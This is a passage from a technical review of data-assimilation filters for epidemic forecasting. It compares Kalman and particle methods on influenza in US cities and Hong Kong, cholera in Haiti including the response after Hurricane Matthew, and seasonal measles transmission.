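They treat R0max in the same way and leave the other quantities to the ordinary filter. Step 4 uses the updated value instead of the raw report so that one noisy week does not cause a large jump.

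On 1,000 artificial outbreaks, the corrected filter predicted the peak week considerably better at leads of one to six weeks. This test favoured the filter because the same SIRS model generated and forecast the outbreaks. On real records from 95 cities between 2003 and 2014, the correction also improved forecasts of peak week, peak height and total infections overall, at leads of up to ten weeks. The correction could reduce accuracy when the state was already well estimated, so Pei and Shaman applied it only to selected ensemble members, using a rule they tuned by computer search.

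The 2019 predictability study instead used the growth of errors to adjust the ensemble before each forecast. It calculated which combination of changes in S and I would grow fastest and widened the ensemble in that direction, because an ensemble too narrow in that direction gives overconfident forecasts. This improved forecasts of weekly incidence one to four weeks ahead in the same cities, mainly around and after the peak.

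### Hong Kong, where influenza has no regular season

*Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* found that accurate retrospective forecasts were possible in temperate regions. Forecasting is harder in the tropics and subtropics. In subtropical Hong Kong, influenza can circulate for most of the year, with epidemics in winter, summer or both. The formula used for US cities cannot produce a summer epidemic there because it assigns the lowest transmission to humid air.

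Yuan, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, changed the formula to match the evidence from warm places, where transmission is high in both very dry and very humid air:

R0(t) = [a q²(t) + b q(t) + c] × [Tc / T(t)]^Texp

The first bracket is a U-shaped function of the humidity q. The second raises transmission when the temperature T is below a threshold Tc and lowers it above that threshold, since the virus survives better in the cold. In a second version, the researchers calculated the seasonal pattern of R0 beforehand, as a ratio to its yearly average. The filter then estimated only its overall level, which could change as new strains arrived.

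The researchers also changed how people lose immunity. In the original model, people lose it at a constant rate. In the alternative, some lose it all at once after a short period and the others lose it gradually. Because there is no quiet season when the filter could be restarted, it ran continuously from 1998, with 500 members. Every week from 1999 to 2019, including during the 2009 pandemic, the researchers forecast the following 26 weeks. The benchmark was SARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from recent weeks and from the same weeks a year earlier.

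| Forecasting approach | Average rank among seven (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Pre-calculated seasonal pattern, mixed loss of immunity | 1.7 |
| Pre-calculated seasonal pattern, gradual loss | 2.5 |
| Humidity and temperature formula, gradual loss | 3.4 |
| Humidity and temperature formula, mixed loss | 3.7 |
| SARIMA | 4.8 |
| No climate, mixed loss | 5.7 |
| No climate, gradual loss | 6.2 |

The SIRS models without climate terms came last, behind a method that contains no epidemiology. They used the same filter and data as the others, but their R0 stayed near its latest estimate for half a year while the real R0 changed with the seasons. The climate terms therefore helped most for forecasts more than a month ahead. The gain was about 4% in the US test, compared with a large gap in Hong Kong. Much of this difference is probably because the US test had short lead times and a regular season.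 The best version was about as accurate for peak week and height as published forecasts for the United States.

Its advantage over SARIMA is probably somewhat smaller in real use. For each SIRS approach, Yuan and colleagues tried 432 combinations of error variance, inflation and a related setting, and kept the one that scored best on the same 21 years. They also took the seasonal pattern from an earlier fit to about two decades of Hong Kong data, so a forecast for 2001 relied partly on data from later epidemics.

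## Six filters compared on the same influenza records

The first forecasts for US cities used the EAKF, a filter built for weather models with far more variables than an epidemic model. To test whether another method works better for influenza, Yang and colleagues ran six filters with the same humidity-driven SIRS model, weekly ILI+ records and observation error variance. The records cover up to 115 cities and seven seasons between 2003 and 2012, excluding the two seasons that the 2009 pandemic disrupted.

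Three of the six are ensemble filters: the perturbed-observation EnKF, the EAKF and the rank histogram filter. The other three are the basic particle filter, iterated filtering and particle MCMC, which all weight model runs. The ensemble filters and the basic particle filter can change the model's four parameters (D, L, R0max and R0min) every week, while iterated filtering and particle MCMC estimate values that stay fixed, or nearly so, for the whole season. For influenza, this difference mattered more than the Gaussian assumption.

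### The particle filter and weight collapse

A particle filter runs many copies of the model, called particles. It doesn't move them towards a report, as a Kalman-type filter does, but changes how much each one counts. Yang and Shaman (2014), in *A simple modification for improving inference of non-linear dynamical systems*, set out the weekly cycle of the basic version:

1. Run every particle forward to the next report.
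2. Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the report, given what that particle predicted.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Calculate the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted particles that would carry the same information. If it is below half the number of particles, draw a new set at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and make all the weights equal again.

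Step 4, resampling, duplicates the good particles and drops the poor ones. The filter then varies the duplicates slightly (regularisation), because identical copies would add nothing.

The five-member ensemble from the worked example shows how this differs from a Kalman update. Its members predicted 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 cases, the report was 130, and V was 500. A particle filter would give them weights of 0.003, 0.04, 0.18, 0.39 and 0.39. The weighted means are 123 cases and a β of 0.61, close to the EAKF's 120 and 0.60. The effective sample size is 2.9 out of 5, so the filter does not resample.

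Suppose the report had been ten times more precise, with V = 50. The particles at 120 and 140 would share nearly all the weight, and resampling would leave only copies of those two. Every particle would then have a β near 0.6 or 0.7, so if the true β later fell to 0.4, no particle would be close to it. The concentration of weight on a few particles is called weight collapse or particle degeneracy, and the loss of variety after resampling is called particle impoverishment.

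A surprising report also causes trouble for a particle filter, because the filter can only reweight the runs it has. If the authority reports 200 cases with V = 500, the member at 140 takes 94% of the weight and the estimate is 139 cases. The Kalman update moves the mean to 167, above every member. That result depends on the Gaussian assumption, but the update can move the ensemble to values that no member had.

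The usual protection against collapse is to run more particles, which takes more computing time. Yang and colleagues needed 10,000 particles for consistent results, compared with 300 members for the ensemble filters. This was practical because their model has only six unknowns and uses one observation a week. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) lists the conditions that make collapse worse: many or very precise observations, a large state, a wrong model and too little randomness in the model's dynamics.

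The size of the state matters because each particle has to fit every part of it at once. If one particle in ten fits any single age group well, and the fits are independent, only one in 10,000 fits four age groups together. Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, faced this problem with Irish COVID-19 counts for four age groups. They used a block particle filter, which weights and resamples each age group separately and then joins the pieces into whole particles. If a particle fits the over-65s well but children badly, the filter can keep the part for the over-65s. The method is approximate because joining pieces from different particles weakens the links between age groups. The analysis, which also estimated the fixed parameters, took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores for four and a half months of daily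 data.

### Iterated filtering

Iterated filtering uses a particle filter to search for the parameter values that make the whole record most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. The search consists of repeated passes through the same data:

1. Give each particle its own parameter values, scattered around a starting guess.
2. Run a particle filter through the record. At each report, add a little random noise to the parameters and resample parameters and compartments together, so that the values that fit better multiply.
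3. At the end of the record, keep the surviving parameter values, set S and I back to their starting conditions, and reduce the noise.
4. Repeat until the noise is almost zero.

MRC-IDE's *Inference with iterated filtering*, a software guide, compares the shrinking noise to simulated annealing, a search method that takes large steps at first and fine ones near the optimum. The noise also makes the search easier. It smooths the likelihood surface and counters particle depletion by adding variety, according to *Iterated filtering*, the manual page of the widely used R package pomp.

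Iterated filtering only requires a model that can be simulated, so the modeller never has to write down the probability of moving from one state to another. *Informing policy via dynamic models*, a study of cholera in Haiti, gives this as a reason for using it, and describes it as the only simulation-based approach of this kind that has worked for maximising the likelihood of arbitrary nonlinear models.

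This noise is used only to search for parameter values and shrinks almost to zero by the last pass, whereas the random walk in β stays at full strength. The parameters therefore hardly move during the final run through the season, even if the epidemic's dynamics change halfway.

The passes can use any filter that can update parameters. *Inference and control of the nosocomial transmission of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, a study of a drug-resistant bacterium that spreads in hospitals, uses the EAKF in them instead of a particle filter.

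### Particle MCMC

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores the possible parameter values by a guided random walk. It proposes new values θ* near the current values θ and accepts or rejects them according to how well they explain the data. That requires the likelihood of the whole record, which has no formula for a stochastic epidemic model. A particle filter supplies an estimate. With the parameters fixed at θ and resampling at every report, the estimate is the product of the average weights:

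L(θ) = ∏ₜ (1/N) Σᵢ p(yₜ | xₜⁱ, θ)

Each average measures how well the N particles predicted one week's report. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) points out that the estimate of each week's likelihood is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs. Because the estimate of the whole product is unbiased too, particle MCMC can use it in place of the true likelihood and still sample from the right posterior, though noisy estimates make it slow. The chain accepts θ* with probability

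min{1, [L(θ*) P(θ*) / L(θ) P(θ)] × [q(θ | θ*) / q(θ* | θ)]}

where P is the prior and q the probability of proposing one set of values from the other. With a flat prior and symmetric proposals, the chain always accepts values with a higher estimated likelihood and accepts values with half the likelihood half the time.

Every proposal needs its own particle filter run over the whole record. A chain of 1,000 proposals with 10,000 particles each would require ten million model runs, compared with 300 for an ensemble filter. *Quick overview of inference methods in PLoM*, the documentation of another software package, describes both particle MCMC and iterated filtering as computationally intensive for this reason. Yang and colleagues repeated each fit only five times because of the computing load.

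All the particles in one run share the same parameters, so particle MCMC, like iterated filtering, cannot change them during a season. Yang and colleagues used the best-fitting proposal from the chain for their fits.

### The rank histogram filter

The EnKF and the EAKF summarise the predicted cases by a mean and a variance, which works badly when the ensemble has two clusters. Suppose the epidemic is over in half the members, which predict about 50 cases, while the other half predict a new wave with about 150. The report is 140, again with V = 500. The EAKF calculates a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,500, moves the mean to 133 and shrinks the spread, which leaves half the members near 113 and half near 154. No member had predicted close to 113 cases, and the report is strong evidence for the new wave.

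The rank histogram filter, which Anderson published in 2010, does not assume that the predicted cases follow a bell curve. It sorts the N members and assigns a probability of 1/(N + 1) to each gap between neighbours and to each of the two tails. It then multiplies this distribution by the likelihood of the report and places the members so that they divide the result into equal shares again. In the example, nearly all the members would end up near 150.

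Like the EAKF, however, the filter still makes the other approximation, which is to use linear regression to adjust S, I and the parameters based on the change in predicted cases.

### A test with a known answer

Yang and colleagues first generated an artificial epidemic with the SIRS model, in a population of 100,000 of whom 60% were susceptible. They set D to 2.27 days, L to 3.86 years, R0max to 3.79 and R0min to 0.97, and used New York's humidity from the winter of 1972–73. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 100 to the weekly numbers of infectious people, and ran each filter 25 times with different random starting values.

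All six filters recovered the epidemic, with correlations to the truth above 0.99 for I and above 0.94 for S, which was not observed directly. By the peak, all six estimates of D and R0max were close to the true values. But this test was easy, because the filters used the same model that generated the epidemic, and because its parameters were constant, as iterated filtering and particle MCMC assume.

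### Fitting the real seasons

The filters differed in how well they fit real influenza seasons. The table gives the average correlation between the fitted and recorded ILI+ curves and the average root-mean-square (RMS) error, in ILI+ units. In the 2010–11 season, some cities had outbreaks with several peaks.

| Method | Parameters during the season | Correlation | RMS error, all seasons | RMS error, 2010–11 |
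|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnKF | change weekly | 0.991 | 126 | 191 |
| EAKF | change weekly | 0.989 | 113 | 171 |
| Rank histogram filter | change weekly | 0.990 | 118 | 143 |
| Basic particle filter | change weekly | 0.985 | 155 | 170 |
| Particle MCMC | fixed | 0.966 | 245 | 304 |
| Iterated filtering | almost fixed | 0.966 | 254 | 301 |

The two methods with fixed parameters had about twice the error of the ensemble filters and produced 68% of the worst tenth of all runs. They handled seasons with a single peak well but did poorly in seasons like 2010–11 in Arizona, when an outbreak of the H3 subtype of influenza A preceded one of the 2009 H1N1 strain. Both methods produced a single peak between the two real ones.

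In the SIRS model, a large first wave leaves too few susceptible people for infections to grow, and immunity lasts for years, so a second large wave soon afterwards is almost impossible if the parameters are constant. The best single set of values is then a compromise that fits neither wave. A filter that can revise its state and parameters every week can raise S or R0max when cases climb again. The rank histogram filter and the basic particle filter followed the two Arizona waves most closely. The EnKF and EAKF followed them only in part, as one would expect if the Gaussian assumption slows the response to an abrupt change.

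The revised values compensate for a second strain that the model doesn't include, so they are poor estimates of biology. Yang and Shaman report that the EAKF needed infectious periods of more than ten days to match some of the records. A close fit also depends partly on how many quantities a method can adjust. A method that can adjust six after every report will follow the reports more closely than one that can adjust two, whether or not it represents the epidemic better.

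Among the methods that adjust weekly, the basic particle filter had the largest overall error. It did worst relative to the ensemble filters in 2003–04 and 2007–08. The cities that were hardest to fit, in Texas, Arizona and Oklahoma, often had several peaks or ILI+ two to four times as high as elsewhere. As in the example with 200 cases, the likely reason is that the filter has no suitable particle to select when an outbreak is larger than any particle predicted.

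According to the article's text, the EnKF had a significantly smaller error than the EAKF, but in its table of errors, the source of the figures above, the EAKF has the smaller error in all seven seasons. The EnKF had the higher correlation and more of the best runs, so the simplest explanation is that the table's two columns were swapped. Yang and colleagues suggest that the random noise in the EnKF makes it more tolerant of outlying reports. The EAKF did better in Anderson's toy atmosphere, but that test used 20 ensemble members, and the noise does far more harm with 20 than with 300.

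### Forecasting the peak

Yang and colleagues then made 26 forecasts for each city and season, one after each of weeks 3 to 28. They picked and scored the predicted peak week by the same rules as in the 2012–13 forecasts.

The large differences in fit mostly disappeared. The three particle methods were slightly better when the predicted peak was one to five weeks ahead. The article's test covers one to four weeks, where they were right 57% of the time and the ensemble filters 49%. The ranges around these averages overlap widely (41% to 72% and 37% to 63%), and the city series are not independent tests, so this is weak evidence that the particle methods predict better. When the predicted peak was two to six weeks in the past, the ensemble filters were right more often, 69% of the time against 60% for the particle methods. Getting this right requires detecting that the season is declining and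 that no larger wave is coming.

Particle MCMC was one of the two worst methods for fitting, but it forecast best close to the peak. When it predicted a peak one week in the future or one week in the past, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the other five filters. The article doesn't explain this. One plausible reason is that most seasons have a single main peak, so constant parameters are nearly correct and the method can use the entire record to estimate them. Filters that revise the parameters weekly rely more on recent reports, so their estimates pick up more of the noise in those reports.

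Part of the particle methods' advantage before the peak may come from having no regression step. The EAKF's linear regression misjudges S while an epidemic is growing, whereas particle methods keep whichever combinations of S and R0max predicted the reports well, whatever the shape of the relation.

The particle methods, however, needed a different measure of confidence. Among 10,000 particles, some always predict implausible peak weeks, and these inflate the variance even when most particles agree. Yang and colleagues found that the share of particles or ensemble members that predicted the most common week was a better guide. Accuracy rose with this share for all six methods, for peaks up to nine weeks ahead.

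### Giving the particles room to move

If the fixed parameters and the lost particles cause the poor fits, letting the methods try new values should help, especially the methods with those problems. Yang and Shaman tested this by resetting S in a random 2% of the particles or members to between 50% and 60% of the population after each update. Most of these outliers disappear at the next update, but if a new strain has arrived, some of them fit the data and the filter multiplies them.

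The change reduced the fitting error of every method, in 75% of runs for the rank histogram filter and 83% to 95% for the others. With it, the particle methods needed 3,000 particles instead of 10,000. Forecasts improved mainly where the explanation predicts. In 2010–11, the accuracy of peak forecasts rose by 11 percentage points for iterated filtering and by 5 for particle MCMC, but by only 1 for the basic particle filter. In most seasons, particle MCMC forecasts became slightly less accurate in some of the weeks before the peak, which fits the idea that the method's rigidity is useful in ordinary years. Yang and Shaman chose the 2% and the range for S after trials on past seasons, so the gain in real-time forecasting could be smaller.

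### Non-Gaussian methods for larger models

For a model with six unknowns, a modeller can choose between these filters based on minor considerations. The choice is harder for agent-based models, which simulate individual people with their homes, contacts and movements. Their state is far too large for an ordinary particle filter, and random chains of infection can produce forecasts with several clusters, which a Kalman filter handles poorly.

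Cocucci, Pulido and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation*, accepted the Gaussian assumption and applied the perturbed-observation EnKF to an agent-based model of COVID-19 with data from the city of Buenos Aires. They call the assumption both the EnKF's main weakness and its main strength, because it can make a small ensemble sufficient. They update the totals in each disease category instead of individual people, then change the status of simulated people until the totals match.

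*Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck and colleagues, 2026) keeps this division but drops the Gaussian assumption. Its update is based on the diffusion models used to generate images. Adding noise in small steps turns any distribution into a standard bell curve, and reversing the steps turns random noise back into samples from the original distribution. The reverse steps require the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density and points towards more probable values. Image generators train a neural network to estimate the score, but this method calculates it directly from the ensemble's forecasts, so it needs no training.

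One cycle works as follows:

1. Run 100 copies of the model, each with its own parameters, and count the susceptible, infectious and resistant people in every region.
2. Start from random noise and follow the reverse steps. At each step, add to the forecast's score a second gradient that points towards the reported counts. Its weight grows from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
3. Compare each copy's forecast with the mean of the updated counts, and average the copies' parameters with more weight on those that came closer. Treat this average as if it were an observation of the parameters, and update them with the same score method.
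4. Reassign randomly chosen people in each region until the simulated counts match the updated ones.

The weights in step 3 resemble those of a particle filter, but this filter uses them only to compute an average. It then generates new samples instead of copying the best old ones, which avoids the loss of diversity that resampling causes.

The main test simulated 4,000 people on a grid of 100 blocks, each with its own transmission and recovery rate, giving 200 unknown parameters. Liang and colleagues deliberately started from wrong values, supplied data for 30 time steps and then ran the model without further data. When the filter corrected only the counts, the estimates followed the epidemic for those 30 steps but went wrong soon afterwards because the parameters were still wrong. When it also corrected the parameters, the forecast of the overall totals stayed accurate up to step 100, although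 errors in individual blocks grew. A second test, with about 6,000 simulated people on a map of part of Toronto, showed the same pattern.

Both tests use artificial epidemics generated by the same simulator that makes the forecasts. The grid test also uses much richer data than real surveillance provides, because the filter receives the numbers of infectious and resistant people in every block with an error of only 10%. Liang and colleagues compare their method with no correction and with correcting the counts alone, and neither test includes an EnKF. The results are good evidence for estimating parameters along with the state, but they don't show how much the non-Gaussian update improves on the simpler EnKF that Cocucci and colleagues had already run on real data.

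## Cholera in Haiti: updating parameters during an outbreak or refitting from scratch

The influenza forecasters could tune their filters on earlier seasons, but cholera forecasters had no earlier epidemic in Haiti to learn from. Cholera appeared there in October 2010, ten months after a catastrophic earthquake, in a population with no immunity. By May 2016 the country had reported almost 800,000 cases and 9,200 deaths.

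Several teams published projections within months. Rinaldo, Bertuzzo and colleagues compared them with the cases later reported in *Reassessment of the 2010–2011 Haiti cholera outbreak and rainfall-driven multiseason projections* (2012). One model had forecast 779,000 cases between March and November 2011, but Haiti reported 324,405 from March to late October. The group's own model matched the reports for five months, then missed a resurgence in June and July that coincided with the rains. Both teams had fitted their models to the early case reports and run them forward without further correction.

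Members of the same group later tested a filter that corrects the model every week (Pasetto, Finger and colleagues, 2017, *Real-time projections of cholera outbreaks through data assimilation and rainfall forecasting*). They replayed the outbreak from December 2010 to the end of 2012 and issued a new forecast after each weekly report, using the case reports and rainfall forecasts available at that date.

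### A model of water, rain and travel

People catch cholera from water or food contaminated with the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*, and patients return the bacteria to the water. The model divides Haiti into 365 watersheds, areas that each drain to a single outlet. Every watershed has the S, I and R compartments of an SIRS model and a concentration of bacteria, B. A susceptible person in watershed i becomes infected at the rate

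F_i = β [ (1 − m) B_i/(K + B_i) + m Σⱼ Q_ij B_j/(K + B_j) ]

The maximum rate of exposure to contaminated water, β, takes the place of the transmission rate. The fraction B/(K + B) is the probability that exposure leads to infection, which is one half when B equals K. A share m of people travel, and Q_ij is the probability that a traveller from i goes to j. This probability is higher when j has a large population and falls with distance, on a scale D.

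The bacteria follow

dB_i/dt = −μ_B B_i + (p/W_i) [1 + φ J_i(t)] G_i − l (B_i − Σⱼ P_ji (W_j/W_i) B_j)

The bacteria die at the rate μ_B. The G_i patients present in the watershed, both residents and visitors, contaminate a water reservoir of volume W_i at the rate p. Rainfall J_i, in millimetres per day, increases this contamination because it washes out latrines and open-air defecation sites. If φ is 0.1, a day with 20 mm of rain triples the contamination. In the last term, bacteria move to the next watershed downstream at the rate l, and P_ji is 1 if watershed j drains into watershed i and 0 otherwise.

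In the model, only a share σ of infected people develop symptoms, and these cases are compared with the reported ones. The others are assumed to gain immunity without contaminating the water.

### Nine unknowns and ten reports a week

Pasetto and colleagues took three constants from earlier work and left nine to estimate: β, m, D, φ, μ_B, l, σ, the rate at which people lose immunity, and a ratio θ that combines p, K and the reservoir size per person. The health ministry published one count per week for each of Haiti's ten departments, so the first seven weeks gave 70 data points.

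Seven weeks of case counts were too few to determine the constants. The group allowed β to lie between 0.01 and 10 per day, and its 90% range still ran from 0.68 to 9.42 after the fit. The estimate of the rainfall coefficient φ was 0.022, compared with 0.111 when the group fitted the full two years. A likely reason, given by Mari, Bertuzzo and colleagues in *On the predictive ability of mechanistic models for the Haitian cholera epidemic*, is that the explosive first phase was fairly dry, so the early counts contained little information about the effect of rain.

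The MCMC calibration searches for constant parameter values that fit all the reports so far. The model is deterministic, so each proposal needs one model run instead of a particle filter. A calibration still takes about 100,000 runs, or roughly a day on 12 processor cores. Each accepted set of constants produces one epidemic curve from October 2010 through the present and into the forecast.

The EnKF starts from 1,000 of these parameter sets, drawn from the seven-week calibration, together with their simulated epidemics. Each week:

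1. Run every member forward with the rainfall that satellites measured.
2. Add up each member's new cases by department and compare the ten totals with the ten reports, after adding random noise to the reports.
3. Use the ensemble's covariances to correct I, R and B in all 365 watersheds, together with the nine parameters.

The update takes less than a second. The same nine parameter values apply to the whole country, so unexpected data from one department change the model everywhere.

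The parameters have no random walk, so their spread can only shrink. To slow this, the group required every parameter to keep more than 80% of its variance at each update. If an update broke this rule, they repeated it, doubling the observation error variance V each time. In the five-member example, where V was 500 and the predicted cases had a variance of 1,000, the rule would raise V to 8,000. The surplus of 30 cases would then move β from 0.5 to only 0.517, compared with 0.6 in the unrestricted update. The rule prevents sudden overconfidence but slows the response. The spread also still narrows, and a parameter that lost 20% of its variance every week would have about a tenth left after ten weeks.

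### Why constants lag, and what a filter gives up

If safer water cuts exposure in week 46 and the modeller refits in week 50, nine tenths of the data still come from the old conditions, so the best-fitting constants are a compromise close to the old values. *Informing policy via dynamic models* points out that the usual squared-error fit can add to the problem because it gives more weight to periods with many cases. A 10% error in a week with 25,000 cases counts as much as a 100% error in a week with 2,500.

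Mari and colleagues tested refitting. They calibrated almost the same watershed model on twelve windows of data, ranging from the first month to the first year, and projected each fit forward using observed rainfall. The model needed six months of data to predict the spring 2011 peak reliably, about one month ahead. Part of this delay arose because the early data were uninformative, which would hamper a filter too. Seven to ten months of data gave much better long projections, but the model still captured the spring 2012 peak poorly. They note that assuming unchanging processes may be a limitation, since hygiene campaigns may have reduced people's exposure.

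A batch fit can allow for changing parameters if the modeller specifies how they change. *Informing policy via dynamic models* added a steady trend to the transmission rate of a national model and estimated a 7.3% decline over the outbreak, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 17.9%. A filter doesn't require the modeller to specify the form of the change, and its forecasts also start close to the latest reports.

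A forecast depends heavily on where the simulation starts. Four teams that projected Haiti's epidemic for a vaccination study ran their models from the initial conditions and expected many more cases without further vaccination. Haiti then had no confirmed cases from February 2019 until September 2022 (Vega Ocasio, Juin and colleagues, 2023, *Cholera Outbreak*). In the teams' results, the simulations that had no cases in 2019–2020 also had none until 2022, so starting from the latest data would have given a very different forecast.

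The filter's estimates don't form a single consistent explanation of the epidemic, because a weekly update can add infected people whom no simulated infection produced, or remove more susceptible people than a watershed has. When that happened, Pasetto and colleagues left the ensemble member's compartments uncorrected.

The estimated parameters are also hard to interpret. In the replay, β seemed to decline over time, which fits the spread of safe water and information about cholera. The immunity-loss rate also drifted, but probably because the early reports contained almost no information about it, since loss of immunity affects an outbreak only once many people have recovered.

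### Which forecasts were better

The group compared the filter with three alternatives. The table gives the typical root-mean-square error of a model run, in weekly cases per department, for forecasts covering the next one, two or three months.

| Forecasting scheme | One month | Two months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, constant parameters | 880 | 1,400 | 1,810 |
| EnKF, compartments only | 1,080 | 1,540 | 2,040 |
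| EnKF, compartments and parameters | 740 | 1,230 | 1,690 |
| The same EnKF, with measured rainfall | 760 | 1,270 | 1,790 |

The full filter had the smallest errors at every lead time. Its errors were 16% smaller than those of MCMC at one month and 7% smaller at three months, but the ranges across the model runs overlap.

Updating the parameters made the larger difference. The filter that corrected only the compartments did worse than the constant parameters it started from, because the wrong parameters pulled the model off course again after every update. During the May to July 2011 peak, which was mainly in the Ouest department, it also wrongly raised the estimated cases in all the other departments, because the ensemble's correlations between departments were wrong then. Correcting the parameters as well greatly reduced this problem.

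The comparison with MCMC is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the article's text, the constants came from the full two years of data, which no real forecaster could have had, but its table labels them as the seven-week calibration. The wide range of errors across individual MCMC runs at one month, from 610 to 1,630, fits the seven-week calibration better. If the table is right, the filter beat constants that nobody had revised for up to two years. Pasetto and colleagues argue against refitting every week but did not compare the filter with weekly refitting.

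Mari and colleagues' results suggest that refitting would have been competitive with the filter at longer leads. Their watershed model had an average error of 963 cases per department per week over forecasts of one to twelve months, less than the filter's error at two months. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and their model used the true rainfall.

Pasetto and colleagues conclude that the forecasts of where cases will occur are reliable for at least one month, long enough to send supplies and staff. The one-month forecasts followed much of the national curve, although they put the June 2011 peak slightly late. The three-month forecasts did not reproduce the data. Even with the filter, the model constantly overestimated cases in Nippes and Sud-Est, two departments that had few.

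An error of 740 is also large next to the typical count. *Increase in Reported Cholera Cases in Haiti Following Hurricane Matthew* (Hulland, Subaiya and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 600,000 cases in the first two years, or an average of just under 600 per department per week. Squaring the errors gives the big peaks most of the weight, so the forecasts were probably closer in a typical week. A simple benchmark, such as carrying last week's count forward, would help to judge them, but the forecasting study has none. *Informing policy via dynamic models* reviewed 32 papers that used dynamic models of Haiti's epidemic and found no non-mechanistic benchmark in any of them.

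The replay also benefited from hindsight. Modellers added rainfall to the model because of the 2011 resurgence, so a forecaster in December 2010 would have had a different model.

### A forecast inside the forecast

Forecasting cholera with a model driven by rain requires a rainfall forecast. Pasetto and colleagues took theirs from the Climate Forecast System, a global model run by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction that forecasts about six months ahead. They added a different random error to the rainfall forecast for each of the 1,000 members, so the spread of the cholera forecast included uncertainty about the weather. They estimated the size of these errors from rainfall up to December 2013, so this step also used later data.

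Using the true rainfall did not improve the forecasts, as the table's last row shows. Pasetto and colleagues infer that the rainfall forecasts were relatively good and that most of the uncertainty came from the epidemic itself. They add that the epidemic may smooth out daily variation in rain, so that only the seasonal pattern matters. The model's response to rain may also have been too inaccurate for better weather data to help. Similarly, average humidity worked better than observed humidity in the influenza studies.

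Averages over two years can hide the weeks when rain matters most. Rinaldo and colleagues used simulated rainfall to project the epidemic from the end of September 2011 and missed a peak late that autumn, probably because their simulations did not include the extreme rain that fell in the first ten days of October.

### After Hurricane Matthew

Hurricane Matthew struck south-western Haiti on 4 October 2016. Suspected cholera cases in the departments of Grande Anse and Sud rose from a few a week to almost 500. *Near real-time forecasting for cholera decision making in Haiti after Hurricane Matthew* (Pasetto, Finger and colleagues, 2018) describes how modellers in Lausanne and epidemiologists working with Médecins Sans Frontières adapted the filter for the emergency.

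The new version tracked 140 communes and used weekly counts for each. *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Cholera during the First Year of the Epidemic* had attributed the inaccurate early predictions partly to reliance on department totals. The group also removed rivers from the model, which had mattered most at the start of the epidemic, and added compartments for vaccinated people.

The forecasts came too late to help choose where to vaccinate. The collaboration began on 18 October and the health ministry settled its plan on 25 October, but the first report did not appear until 11 November, the day the campaign started. The second came out on 23 December, five weeks after the campaign ended. The published results come from a later version of the model than the one used in the emergency reports.

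The forecast of a second peak depended heavily on rainfall. The group ran the model from 29 October to the end of the year with three rainfall inputs: a mixture of 24 recent forecasts, the wettest of the 24, and the rainfall that satellites later measured.

| Rainfall used | Cases expected in Haiti | Chance of a further rise in weekly cases in Sud |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 24 forecasts | 7,274 | 15.6% |
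| Wettest forecast | 10,384 | 70% |
| Measured afterwards | 6,955 | 6% |

Two weeks later, the highest daily rainfall in the forecast mixture had dropped from 78 mm to 33 mm. In the wettest case, the model still produced a second peak, but it was later and smaller.

Projections that included the vaccination matched the reported cases in both departments more closely than those without it. The model was less accurate for individual communes. It predicted too few cases in Jérémie, the largest commune in Grande Anse. It also predicted low risk in some unvaccinated communes where cases then rose, such as Abricots and Tiburon.

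In the first projection run with measured rain, vaccination prevented 943 cases by the end of December, with a 90% range of 733 to 1,394. The range leaves out much of the uncertainty. The group had assumed that the vaccine was 87% effective and reached 90% of people, but later found that 60% coverage with a perfect vaccine fitted the reports almost exactly as well as full coverage with a 60% effective one, and only slightly better than the original assumption. The data therefore constrained little more than the product of coverage and effectiveness. Any change in the water and hygiene programmes running at the same time would also bias the estimate.

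Hulland and colleagues examined the same weeks with a regression on daily reports, adjusted for season and rainfall. Nationally, cases jumped after the storm and then declined until 19 November, when their data end. In the cholera model, vaccine protection begins a week after the dose, so vaccination can explain hardly any of that decline. Like the filter, the regression has trouble separating faster transmission from better reporting, since both raise the counts, and surveillance in the damaged departments became more intensive after the storm.

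The hurricane still shows why a filter is useful when conditions change suddenly. One of the models re-examined in *Informing policy via dynamic models* was also driven by rainfall, but with constant parameters it could not account for the increase in transmission after Matthew. Adding a separate hurricane effect improved the fit, but this required knowing when the storm had struck.

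## Measles: a transmission rate that follows the seasons

The school year changes measles transmission at about the same time every year, whereas nobody knows months ahead when a hurricane will speed up cholera transmission. Before vaccination, measles infected nearly every child. Children passed it on mostly during term, and births kept adding susceptible children. A filter that lets β take a random walk has to detect the summer drop each year. *An approach to periodic, time-varying parameter estimation using nonlinear filtering* (Arnold and Lloyd, 2017) instead constrains β to repeat every year and uses the filter to estimate the shape of the cycle.

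### Twelve constants that repeat

Their model is the SEIR model with births and deaths added at equal rates. They compare their method with parameter drift, the usual random walk, here on β itself instead of its logarithm and with steps of standard deviation σ_ξ. Nothing in a random walk connects one June with the next. The periodic method divides a cycle of known length p into ℓ equal segments and gives each segment its own constant:

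β(t) = βₖ when (t mod p) lies between (k − 1)p/ℓ and kp/ℓ, for k = 1, …, ℓ

For measles, p is one year and ℓ is 12, so β₁ applies every January and β₇ every July. The augmented state includes the 12 constants, the starting values S(0), E(0) and I(0), and the reporting fraction ρ, for a total of 16 unknown parameters. A perturbed-observation EnKF estimates them all from the case reports.

In the first January, only β₁ has affected the number of cases, so any correction to the other 11 constants comes from chance correlations. The estimate of each constant starts to improve when its month arrives, and every later year adds information about the same 12 constants. A cosine would need fewer constants, but it imposes a smooth, symmetrical curve that doesn't match the pattern of school holidays. With drift, there is only one transmission parameter to estimate, but the modeller has to choose σ_ξ.

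### The test on simulated measles

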